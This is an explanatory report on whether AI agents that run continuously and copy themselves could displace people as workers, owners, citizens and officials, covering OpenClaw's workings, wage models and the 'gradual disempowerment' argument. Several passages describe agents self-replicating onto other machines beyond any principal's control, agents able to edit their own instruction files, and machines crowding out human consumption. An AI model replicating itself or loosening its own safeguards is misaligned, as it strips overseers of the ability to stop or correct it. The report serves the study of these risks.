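# Could AI agents that run continuously and copy themselves displace people in markets and institutions?

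## What it means for an AI agent to run continuously, copy itself and take a person's place

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, that can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Some agents now run day and night, and because an agent is software, whoever runs one can start another, or a thousand more, without training anyone. Could such agents replace people in markets and institutions, as workers, traders, managers, owners, citizens and officials? If they did, would people's wishes still affect what happens?

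An agent's ability to run continuously and its ability to copy itself would each matter less without the other. Hospitals and factories already stay open all night by hiring shifts, so an agent that never stops gives employers a cheaper version of something they can already buy. Spreadsheets can be copied perfectly, but each copy sits idle until a person opens it. When agents have both abilities, the number of jobs they can fill depends on computing power and money, and no longer on how many people are free to start them. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) similarly treat continuous operation as a difference of degree between agents and people, and exact copying as a difference in kind. Both work at a company, Fewsats, and argue for rebuilding digital infrastructure to suit agents, so their paper describes what agents could do more than how they have been observed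 to perform.

The question is older than today's AI agents. In the essay "If Uploads Come First" (1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined human minds running on computers and asked what happens to wages once employers can copy a worker. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, focused on control rather than wages in "What failure looks like" (2019). In one of his scenarios, AI systems get steadily better at hitting measurable targets while human judgement counts for less and less, with no single moment of takeover. Later writers used the term "gradual disempowerment" for this kind of loss through many small replacements.

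Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, date OpenAI's first agent, the web-browsing Operator, to January 2025 and its programming agent Codex to May. They also observe that economists had until then studied AI mostly as a tool of production and had given little thought to software that makes its own transactions. Always-on agents reached the general public in September 2026, when Meta released Muse on the 8th and OpenAI released Dots on the 29th, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). The Japanese edition of OpenAI's summary of the launch event, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), presents the new agents as able to take on continuing roles.

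### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, so no person has to start it each time, and it keeps a memory between sessions. OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computer or a rented server, is a clear example because it is open source and anyone can inspect its parts.

The agent's language model takes in text, produces text and stores nothing between calls. An ordinary program called the gateway runs continuously and connects the model to messaging services, files and tools. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw's gateway prompts the model to read a checklist file, follow it, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The gateway discards this acknowledgement, so the owner doesn't see it. These prompts continue day and night unless the owner sets active hours. Owners can also schedule jobs for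 exact times, and some events, such as the end of a background task, can prompt the model early.

An OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it relies on text files. In *AGENTS.md*, the default instruction file, the developers tell the agent, “You wake up fresh each session.” The gateway gives the model files containing operating instructions, a description of the agent's persona, a profile of the owner, notes on tools, recent daily notes and a shorter set of long-term memories. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026) also describes a small database that stores passages of text with numerical codes for their meaning, so that the agent can search old notes by topic.

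The model then acts by writing a request to use a tool. The gateway carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. The default instructions let the agent read files and search the web freely, but require it to ask before it sends an email or posts in public. Because the agent can edit the file that contains these instructions, they are a weaker safeguard than OpenClaw's approval step, which holds risky actions until a person releases them.

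An agent needs a means of payment to make purchases. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill describes one from the payments company Stripe. The agent files a request that explains the purchase, the owner approves it on a phone, and the agent receives a card number that works once, with limits on amount, currency and merchant. The agent never receives the owner's real card details. Stripe gives the example of an OpenClaw agent that watches a popular restaurant for a free table and pays the deposit. At launch, every request needed a person's approval, but Hill announced plans to let owners set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without approval.

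Before a session ends or the gateway compresses a long conversation, the agent writes down what later sessions will need. Every few days it reviews the daily notes, moves what is worth keeping into long-term memory and deletes what is out of date.

Suppose an agent works for a small grocery. At three in the morning the gateway wakes it to go through a checklist, which includes checking messages from suppliers. A dairy has cancelled Tuesday's delivery, so the agent finds a second dairy in its notes, drafts an order and files a request for a card. The shop's manager approves the request at six, and the agent places the order and records it. When a new session starts at half past six, it reads that record and so does not order the milk again. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same arrangement in a study of six agents that ran on a modified OpenClaw for about twelve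 weeks. One agent's logs describe a self without memory that reads its predecessor's diary each time it wakes.

Each time an agent wakes, it costs money, even when nothing happens. By OpenClaw's figures, a session that carries the full conversation history takes in about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), while a stripped-down session takes in 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 wakings a day, that is roughly 4.8 million tokens with the full history, or 100,000 to 240,000 with stripped-down sessions. OpenClaw 2.0 has since changed the memory and the automations, among much else, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

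An agent that runs every half hour may still do little. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept OpenClaw agents running day and night for two weeks in February 2026, each on its own virtual machine. People initiated most of what the agents did. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. An update partly fixed this, but the agents still did not use the schedule to pursue a goal in stages unless somebody explained how. Instead, they asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even though its owner had told it to act on its own.

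Some of that passivity probably came from the settings. Masumori and colleagues removed the default text that casts the agent as an assistant and keeps it silent until someone addresses it, and they report a shift from reactive to spontaneous activity. However, they did not run a controlled experiment, and they changed many other things too. They also had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures. OpenAI has since built initiative into a mass-market product. According to Riley, a Dots agent with no task looks for ways to help, though during that search it can only read its owner's apps. One early tester's agent noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval.

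### Three kinds of copying

An agent's continuity comes from its files, so copying it is simple. Anyone who duplicates the folder and starts a second gateway with the same model has a second agent with the same history. The two then diverge as each writes its own notes. Each running copy is called an instance. Public discussion of agents that "copy themselves" often conflates three arrangements, which differ in who starts the instances, who pays for them and who can stop them.

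The simplest way to copy an agent is for its operator to start more instances. Programmers do this routinely, and Anthropic's agent Claude Code has a screen that lists all the background sessions a user has started across their projects. The operator pays for every session and can close any of them.

Agents also routinely start helpers inside their operator's account. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sub-agents*, a helper starts by default with only a description of its task, but the agent can request a fork, which also gives the helper a copy of the conversation so far. The default settings allow five active helpers per session and eight at once overall, and helpers cannot start their own helpers. The operator can loosen these limits and can stop every helper with a single command. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command that splits one large change to a program among 5 to 30 helpers,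 each of which submits its part as a proposed change.

In self-replication, the agent itself sets up a working copy on another computer. It has to gain access to the machine, install the software, supply either the model or a connection to one, and start the copy. Researchers test agents for this ability, but businesses don't use it.

Agents do not need to self-replicate to displace people on a large scale. A chain with 500 shops can pay to run an agent in each one. Self-replication raises a different problem, because it could leave agents running that no principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) is paying for or can switch off.

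Two things limit what copying achieves. Each instance has its own costs for computing, tools, fees and failed attempts, so running a thousand costs about a thousand times as much as running one. Copies also share their faults. Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents shop for people and sometimes choose wrongly, prices still reflect what people want, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are random and independent. Mistakes by instances of one model are unlikely to be independent, because if one instance misjudges a product, the rest will tend to misjudge it in the same direction.

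### Doing a task, holding a role, losing influence

In this report, a participant holds a role in a market or institution, with the powers, duties and claims that belong to it, and a tool is something the holder uses. When the grocery's agent orders milk, the shop owes the dairy the money and owns the milk, so the agent is a tool. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino define a market participant more broadly, as any entity that can process information, make decisions and act on economic principles such as supply and demand. Their definition is less useful here because it already covers the grocery's agent, as well as a ten-line program that buys a share whenever its price drops.

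This distinction is becoming harder to see. Riley reports that OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that receive their own identity and credentials from an employer to do one defined job, such as procurement. The employer can still withdraw those credentials. Masumori and colleagues found that an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or any standing by itself, and the law does not treat it as a person.

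But an agent can displace a participant without becoming one. At the grocery, for example, the agent at first watches the stock, writes to suppliers and drafts the weekly rota, which the manager used to do herself. She still chooses the suppliers, sets the prices and decides whom to hire. This is task displacement, in which an agent does work that a person used to do, but a person still holds the role.

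Then the manager leaves, and the owner does not replace her. The owner lets the agent order within a monthly limit, set prices and hire staff. At the end of each month, the owner reads a report. This is role displacement, in which an agent makes the decisions that belonged to a role and no person makes them. It would also have happened if the manager had stayed but approved every request within seconds without reading it. Having a person approve each purchase guards against this only while there are few enough purchases for that person to think about each one.

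The owner may have gained influence. If she wants local cheese on the shelves, the agent orders it that day, whereas a manager might have argued. Human influence is the degree to which what people want changes what markets and institutions do, and replacing one shop's manager with an agent need not reduce it. The owner's position would be different if nearly every shop in the region ran on instances of the same agent, most orders came from customers' own agents, and she could neither follow the reasons for her agent's choices nor find a person able to take over. She would still have the right to dismiss the agent, but doing so would ruin the business, so the right would no longer change anything. Customers and staff who disliked how the shop ran would have nowhere different to go.

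The three conditions require different evidence. Test scores and sales of agents are relevant to task displacement. Establishing role displacement requires finding out who made the decisions, regardless of job titles. Loss of influence can be observed only when people want a different outcome, try to get it and fail.

### The roles at issue

How far an agent can go in a role depends on what gives the holder power in the first place.

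| Role | What the holder's power rests on | How agents could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Employers need the work, and workers can withhold it | Instances do the same work for less |
| Trader | Capital, information, speed and access to a market | Agents react faster and watch more markets at once |
| Consumer | Money, and the freedom to buy elsewhere | An agent chooses for the consumer, and chooses badly or with a bias |
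| Manager | Authority from the owner, and knowledge that the owner lacks | The owner gives the authority to an agent |
| Owner | Legal title: the right to profits, to sell, to appoint and dismiss | The owner keeps the title but cannot judge or replace the agent |
| Citizen | The vote, and the state's need for taxes, labour and cooperation | The state comes to need citizens less |
| Official | An office under the law, with power to make binding decisions | The official signs what an agent has prepared |

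Workers, traders and managers have power largely because other people need their work. A cheaper or better substitute takes that power away without any change in the law, and copying an agent makes such substitutes plentiful. Owners, citizens and officials are better protected, since an agent cannot gain a vote or a title deed by doing good work. But like the grocery owner, they could keep their rights while agents make the decisions.

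The roles also support one another. Most people pay for what they consume out of wages, and states raise much of their revenue by taxing work, so a person who loses the role of worker also loses some influence as a consumer and as a citizen. How much influence they lose depends first on what happens to wages when employers can copy a worker.

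## Economic models of workers that can be copied

If an employer can start another instance of an AI agent whenever there is more work, the cost of running the agent limits what a person can earn for the same work. Suppose a grocery pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour. If an agent costs r dollars an hour to run and takes h hours to do what she does in one hour, it does an hour's worth of her work for r × h dollars. If r is 3 and h is 2, that is $6, and the owner has no reason to pay anyone more than that for the same work.

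A cheap substitute usually becomes more expensive as more employers hire it. If every shop in the region replaced its bookkeeper with a student at $6 an hour, students would soon become scarce and could ask for more. Agents don't become scarce in this way as long as the thousandth instance costs the same $3 an hour as the first. The wage for the task then cannot stay above r × h, however many shops want their books done.

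The ceiling applies only to this task, so the bookkeeper can avoid it by moving to work that agents do badly. The agent's cost also has to include everything it needs to do the task. If an employee on $30 an hour spends twenty minutes checking the result, the ceiling rises from $6 to $16. Even so, agents already cost much less than people for some tasks. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, compares the costs of fixing a software bug. A software engineer who takes an hour might earn $50 to $100, while OpenAI's GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 when it can do the job at all.

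### When computing is scarce

The $6 ceiling assumes that anyone who wants an agent can have one at running cost. If every chip is busy and an agent could earn $50 an hour writing software, the grocery has to outbid the software firm, so two agent-hours now cost it $100. The bookkeeper is cheaper at $30, though neither her skill nor the agent's has changed. Economists call this comparative advantage, the principle that a job is best left to whoever gives up least by doing it. It can protect her even from an agent that works twice as fast as she does. With h at one half, the ceiling is $25 when agent-hours are worth $50, but only $1.50 when they sell at running cost.

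The protection lasts only as long as agent-hours stay valuable elsewhere. As companies install more chips, they fill the most profitable uses and move on to less profitable ones. Once the next agent-hour is worth only $10, competition from the slower agent caps the bookkeeper's hourly wage at $20, and the bookkeeper must take a pay cut or leave. Economists who agree about what agents can do can therefore still disagree about wages, because they disagree about whether the supply of computing will grow faster than the uses for it.

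### How many instances can run

The number of instances that can run at once is the available computing power divided by the computing power each instance needs. Researchers know fairly well how much is available but disagree widely about how much it takes to replace a person.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It calculated from OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, then combined two ways of converting tokens into workers. The first assumes a person produces tokens at the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to 80 million workers. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people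 an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI also noted that dividing OpenAI's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain gives about 100,000 workers.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, puts the number of digital employees worldwide in early 2026 at 6.8 million, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure for one company. Its author assumes that a digital employee produces 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times the human thinking speed in Epoch AI's calculation, and that half the computing capacity stands idle to cover peaks in demand. One of the blog's methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI providers, so it measures current purchases rather than what the chips could produce.

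The supply of AI chips sets a rough upper limit on how much work agents can do. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. The world's AI chips now equal about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. At Milkweed's rate, these chips could do 40 million hours of expert work every hour. Because agents can run around the clock, that would match the work of about 170 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with Milkweed's count of roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. The true number is lower, since chips also train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI used only about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025.

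The growth of this number matters more than its present size. AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that pace, the 170 million would pass 1 billion in about eighteen months. Forecasters who expect better software as well as more chips predict larger gains. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing capacity to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

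Computing capacity may not keep growing this fast. According to Epoch AI's article on frontier labs, spending on AI infrastructure is close to $1 trillion a year, so building still faster would require dramatic economic changes. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also point out that chips are improving more slowly, with the yearly gain in microprocessor performance falling from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. If neither chips nor algorithms improve, doubling the amount of computing doubles its cost. These chip figures predate the current boom, however, and companies have so far kept capacity growing by spending more.

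Agents may also find new uses for computing as fast as companies install it. For example, an agent that checks its work ten times uses more tokens than one that checks once. If customers want the extra checking, the value of an agent-hour can stay high even as the number of chips doubles.

### Three models of wages

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled this change when computers still seemed mainly to increase the demand for skilled workers. In the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, and a sufficiently intelligent machine counts as labour. While such machines are too expensive to buy, wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep buying them until a machine's labour earns just enough to justify its price. Wages then fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, wages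 do too, and may fall below what a person needs to live on. World output meanwhile grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson thought this model conservative, and cited a projection from past growth that placed the start of very fast growth around 2025. No such acceleration had appeared by late 2026.

Computers in that model become able to do every human job at once, though Hanson also worked out a version with gradual automation. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the gradual process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a person can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that tasks needing the least are automated first. As automation advances, machines take on more tasks and people work on the fewer that remain. People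 earn more than machines only while they are scarcer relative to the number of tasks each does. That premium disappears when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour.

Wages can therefore collapse before automation is complete. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%, and the premium is gone when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, although the last eleventh still needs people. If society builds up more capital, the threshold moves higher. Korinek and Suh accordingly describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four versions of it:

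| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow with output, by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

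In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage collapses to a little over a third of its starting level. Under full automation it stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 66% towards zero as capital accumulates.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI arrives and computing grows without limit, and works out where wages end up. The wage ceiling in his model has the same form as r × h. It is the value of a unit of computing multiplied by the number of units needed to reproduce a person's work. Wages settle at or below that level. They don't keep falling as they do in Hanson's model, because each additional unit of computing eventually adds the same amount to output. A person's work therefore keeps some value, because it saves computing. But output grows without limit while wages don't, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

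People may keep some kinds of work permanently. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. He suggests energy, logistics and science as possible bottlenecks, and hospitality, crafts and live performance as possibly supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost. In Hanson's model, people keep the services that buyers insist on getting from a person. In Korinek and Suh's, they keep the tasks that are too complex for machines and any that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges.

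Restrepo's end state, in which labour's share of income is negligible, may be a long way off, because it requires computing power far greater than that of billions of human brains combined. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes the world's computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Along the way, wages adjust gradually if automation is limited by a shortage of computing power, but if computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once.

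Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before any automation. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Thompson and colleagues reply that this compares full automation with none, but today's workers already live with partial automation, and moving from partial to full could make them worse off. The zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and its workers would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the need for such inputs weakens the argument, but expects AGI to increase the supply of many of them.

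Korinek and Suh's results suggest that scarce inputs could greatly affect wages. In one of their scenarios, wages rise forever. When they added minerals in fixed supply, whose owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about ten years, and people lost their premium over machines after 25 years.

### Would much stronger agents trade with people?

In all three models, people and machines work in one economy. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if agents become much more capable than people, the two groups may stop trading with each other.

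In this model, each participant spends fixed proportions of its money on its own products and on other participants' products each period, and the total amount of money never changes. A buyer therefore has to consider both what a dollar buys and whether it will come back. Suppose an agent spends all its money with one person. If she buys only from herself, she ends up with all the money, and each dollar she spends gives her *a* units of benefit. If she buys only from the agent, the money circulates, she holds half of it on average, and each dollar she spends gives her *b* units. She does at least as well buying from the agent only if *b* is at least twice *a*.

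Cai and colleagues then take two powerful agents and two people, and assume that a dollar always buys more from either agent than from either person. The agents never buy from the people, so any money that people spend on the agents never comes back to them. The people therefore do better to trade only with each other.

The conclusion depends on prices staying fixed. In an ordinary market, people running out of money would cut their prices until the agents found them worth hiring. The model also gives each seller only one kind of product, which rules out comparative advantage. Suppose an agent with a robot body can write ten programs or clean ten rooms in an hour, while a person can write one program or clean five rooms. If they swap one program for two rooms, both gain. The agent gets two rooms cleaned in the time it would take to clean one itself, and the person gets a program for cleaning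 two rooms, when writing it herself would take as long as cleaning five. Cai and colleagues list different products, a growing money supply and impatient buyers as topics for later work.

The agents in this model also keep what they earn. If people owned the agents, they would receive this money as profit. So the result applies at most to agents that own themselves, sell at fixed prices and offer better value than people at every task. Comparative advantage restores some gain from trade, but that gain may not be enough for a person to live on. If computing becomes cheap enough, a person who cleans rooms could still earn less than food costs.

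### Agent economies that leak into the human one

Even agents that traded only with one another could affect people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. It calls a sandbox economy permeable if effects can pass between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they can't. It also distinguishes sandbox economies that somebody designed from those that emerged on their own.

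They argue that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless because nothing of value could leave it. They think current trends lead to the other extreme, an undesigned and fully permeable agent economy, which amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy. Designers could aim for something in between. For example, if two people's assistants try to book the same hotel room, one could give way in return for payment in a currency that only agents use, then spend it later on something its own user cares about more. People could supervise exchanges between that currency and dollars, which would make it harder for a crash among agents to spread. But no single company can keep the boundary closed, because others can still connect their agents to the wider economy.

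Agents put a ceiling on human wages only where they sell to the same customers as people. Keeping them out of those markets would remove the ceiling, but people would also lose the cheaper goods. The two economies could still compete for electricity, land and chips. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that shows a worst case of this kind of competition. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some are defective and more than replace themselves, and nobody can reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome, the defective machines take over, all production goes into making machines, and people consume nothing. This result depends on the machines being hard to tell apart. An operator who sees what each instance is doing and pays its bill has both the means and a motive to stop a defective one.

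### Objections and replies

Economists often respond to fears of automation by arguing that if agents do nine tenths of a job almost for free, the last tenth limits output, so people who can do it should become more valuable. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages do rise for as long as enough hard tasks remain and capital grows fast enough. But wages can also fall in the same model, because people whose tasks have been automated compete for the remaining work. If people differ in skill, a shrinking group of top workers may earn ever more while most workers lose. Restrepo adds that the more a bottleneck task pays, the more computing it is worth using to automate it. The remaining tasks therefore protect most workers only if machines cannot do them at any price and there are enough of them to employ most of the people who need work.

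Buyers may also prefer a human provider. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, whose value comes from watching people struggle and achieve. Restrepo replies that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines a tireless AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, and asks whether a patient would still insist on a person. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it hardly applies to sport.

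Wages also depend on how large this demand is. In Hanson's model, if services that only people can provide keep a constant share of output, wages rise with the economy even after machines take the other jobs. In his example that share is 5%, down from 25% for all human labour before. Wages would first fall to a fifth of their old level relative to output. At the model's growth rate they would take a little over five years to recover, and much longer if growth were slower.

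Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is low, if the economy is large enough. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, gives an example in which output can grow without any workers and labour's share is small, yet wages are high because people and machines still complement each other a little.

These three models measure wages in goods, not dollars, so the wage falls they predict already account for lower prices. Cheaper goods made by agents could help people who own little, but how much depends on what they buy. Suppose the bookkeeper's pay drops from $30 to $6 an hour. Half of her old budget went on things that are now 90% cheaper, and the other half on rent, which has not changed. Her old way of life costs 55% of what it did, but she earns only 20% of what she did, so she can afford just over a third of it. Cheap goods would make up for low pay only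 if housing, energy and other things in limited supply became cheap too.

### What the models leave out

The models include little detail about who owns the agents. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it gets back as profit whatever it loses in wages. Hanson notes that people's incomes could rise quickly while wages fall, if people keep a constant share of capital. Someone who owns no capital gets only the wage.

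Ownership of the chips is already concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Agents may concentrate ownership in other industries too. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms have stopped growing partly because people are hard to coordinate and slow to pass on what they know. When one instance of an agent learns something useful, its firm can copy the improvement to all the others, which favours firms that already run many instances.

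Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either would require a political decision, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power from their wealth. Workers might then receive less than even the wage that the models predict. None of the three models includes voters or a government, so they cannot be used to predict whether people who depended on such payments could make a government continue them.

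## The argument that people lose influence when they are no longer needed, and the replies

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) took up the political side of the question in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that made the term common. They ask why firms and governments pay attention to what people want, and whether this would continue if AI did the work. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

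1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, custom and consent.
2. AI will become a competitive substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and states to use the substitute, even where their leaders would prefer not to.
4. Votes, ownership and laws will protect people less once institutions can manage without them.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will make one another worse.

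Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. The first is deliberate action, through voting or buying from someone else. The second is indirect, because institutions need people to do their work. A ministry that plans something cruel needs clerks to draw up lists and drivers to act on them, and some of these people will refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. This check is easy to overlook because ministries have always needed staff.

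### The economy, the state and culture

People influence what firms produce by working and by spending their wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people both as workers and as the ones who decide whom to hire and where to invest. People would then receive and spend a smaller share of the economy's income, and firms would have less reason to produce what they want. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, they could no longer afford what they need to live.

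A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in its offices and security forces would have less reason to fear such refusals. It might run efficiently and still give citizens no way to change what it does.

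Culture has so far depended on people to make it and pass it on, and a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems produce and increasingly select much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because they exploit human weaknesses.

The three systems also affect one another. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying, a government that depends on the company's taxes has reason to listen, and AI-written news can make the arrangement seem natural.

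### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

No society has ever managed without its people's work, so the evidence is indirect. Writers often compare a future state funded by AI with present states funded by oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI tokens, predicts that governments which collect most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as precedents and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have no way to remove their rulers. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that people will lose influence more than it supports a prediction that they will be poor.

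Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable to their citizens. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with less democratic government, after he controlled for other differences between countries. He also found some support for two explanations: governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, which reduces demands for a say in government, and they can afford stronger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. If they are right, oil states are less accountable mostly for reasons unrelated to oil.

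Norway has exported oil since the 1970s and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. Norwegian women and men all had the vote by 1913, more than half a century before the first big oil discovery, so voters could already decide how to use the money. This suggests that the order of events matters, and *Position* accordingly urges governments to pass AI taxes before they come to depend on AI companies. But Norway still needs its people, most of whom work and pay high taxes. Its example can show that good institutions survive a large income that takes few workers to produce, but not that they would survive if the country needed hardly any workers.

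Another difficulty for the argument is that a group can be indispensable and still have almost no influence, as in the small Gulf states. Close to nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and the country would stop functioning without their work, yet they have no say in its government. Qatari citizens do much less of the work and receive free services and well-paid public jobs. The foreign workers have little influence because employers can replace any one of them, and agents that copy themselves would make nearly every worker as easy to replace.

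Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their claims after they stop working. In rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending, and few politicians dare to cut it. But the workers who support them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners also depend on the state's finances. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when its creditors demanded savings. Pensioners show that a minority can live well on claims that a working majority respects, but nobody has observed a country in which almost everyone lives on such claims instead of working.

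### Will agents really take nearly every role?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will replace people quickly or to that extent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and changing how people and organisations work, which takes much longer. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, while people's jobs shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also expect the market to discourage the use of poorly controlled agents, which make too many expensive mistakes to be worth using.

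AI has become far more capable since they wrote, but the gap between capability and social change has not closed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that people who expected AI to sideline humanity would, five or ten years ago, have predicted much more unemployment from today's systems than there is. He also admitted that he could be wrong, and said that many foundations of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people.

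Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't determine whether they are eventually displaced. Factories eventually all switched to electricity. An always-on agent may also spread faster than the electric motor did, because it uses computers and payment systems that businesses already have. Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply to Kulveit and colleagues is therefore that people will continue to do the work of supervision. This preserves people's influence only if the supervisors understand what they approve and can refuse it.

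*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gives a reason to doubt that people who keep their jobs will always keep their influence. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which relying on an assistant distorts people's picture of reality, leads them to make value judgements that aren't their own, or leads them to act against their values. Following advice isn't enough to count. The paper predicts that people will compete first against teams of people and AI, and only later against autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what their human members value, important work could stop reflecting human values even while people still hold every job.

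Competition is stronger in some places than in others. A grocery that charges more because a person manages it may lose its customers within a year, but a court has no direct competitor. The pressure on courts and ministries comes from budgets, workload and rivalry with other states, and a legislature can resist all three if its voters are willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest for firms in crowded markets and for armies, because those that fall behind may not survive.

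### Can people keep their influence by owning AI?

If agents do the work, people could live on what they own. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, a paper from 2025, leaves this possibility aside in its simple formal model. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines people's economic power as their share of all income from labour:

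P = w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

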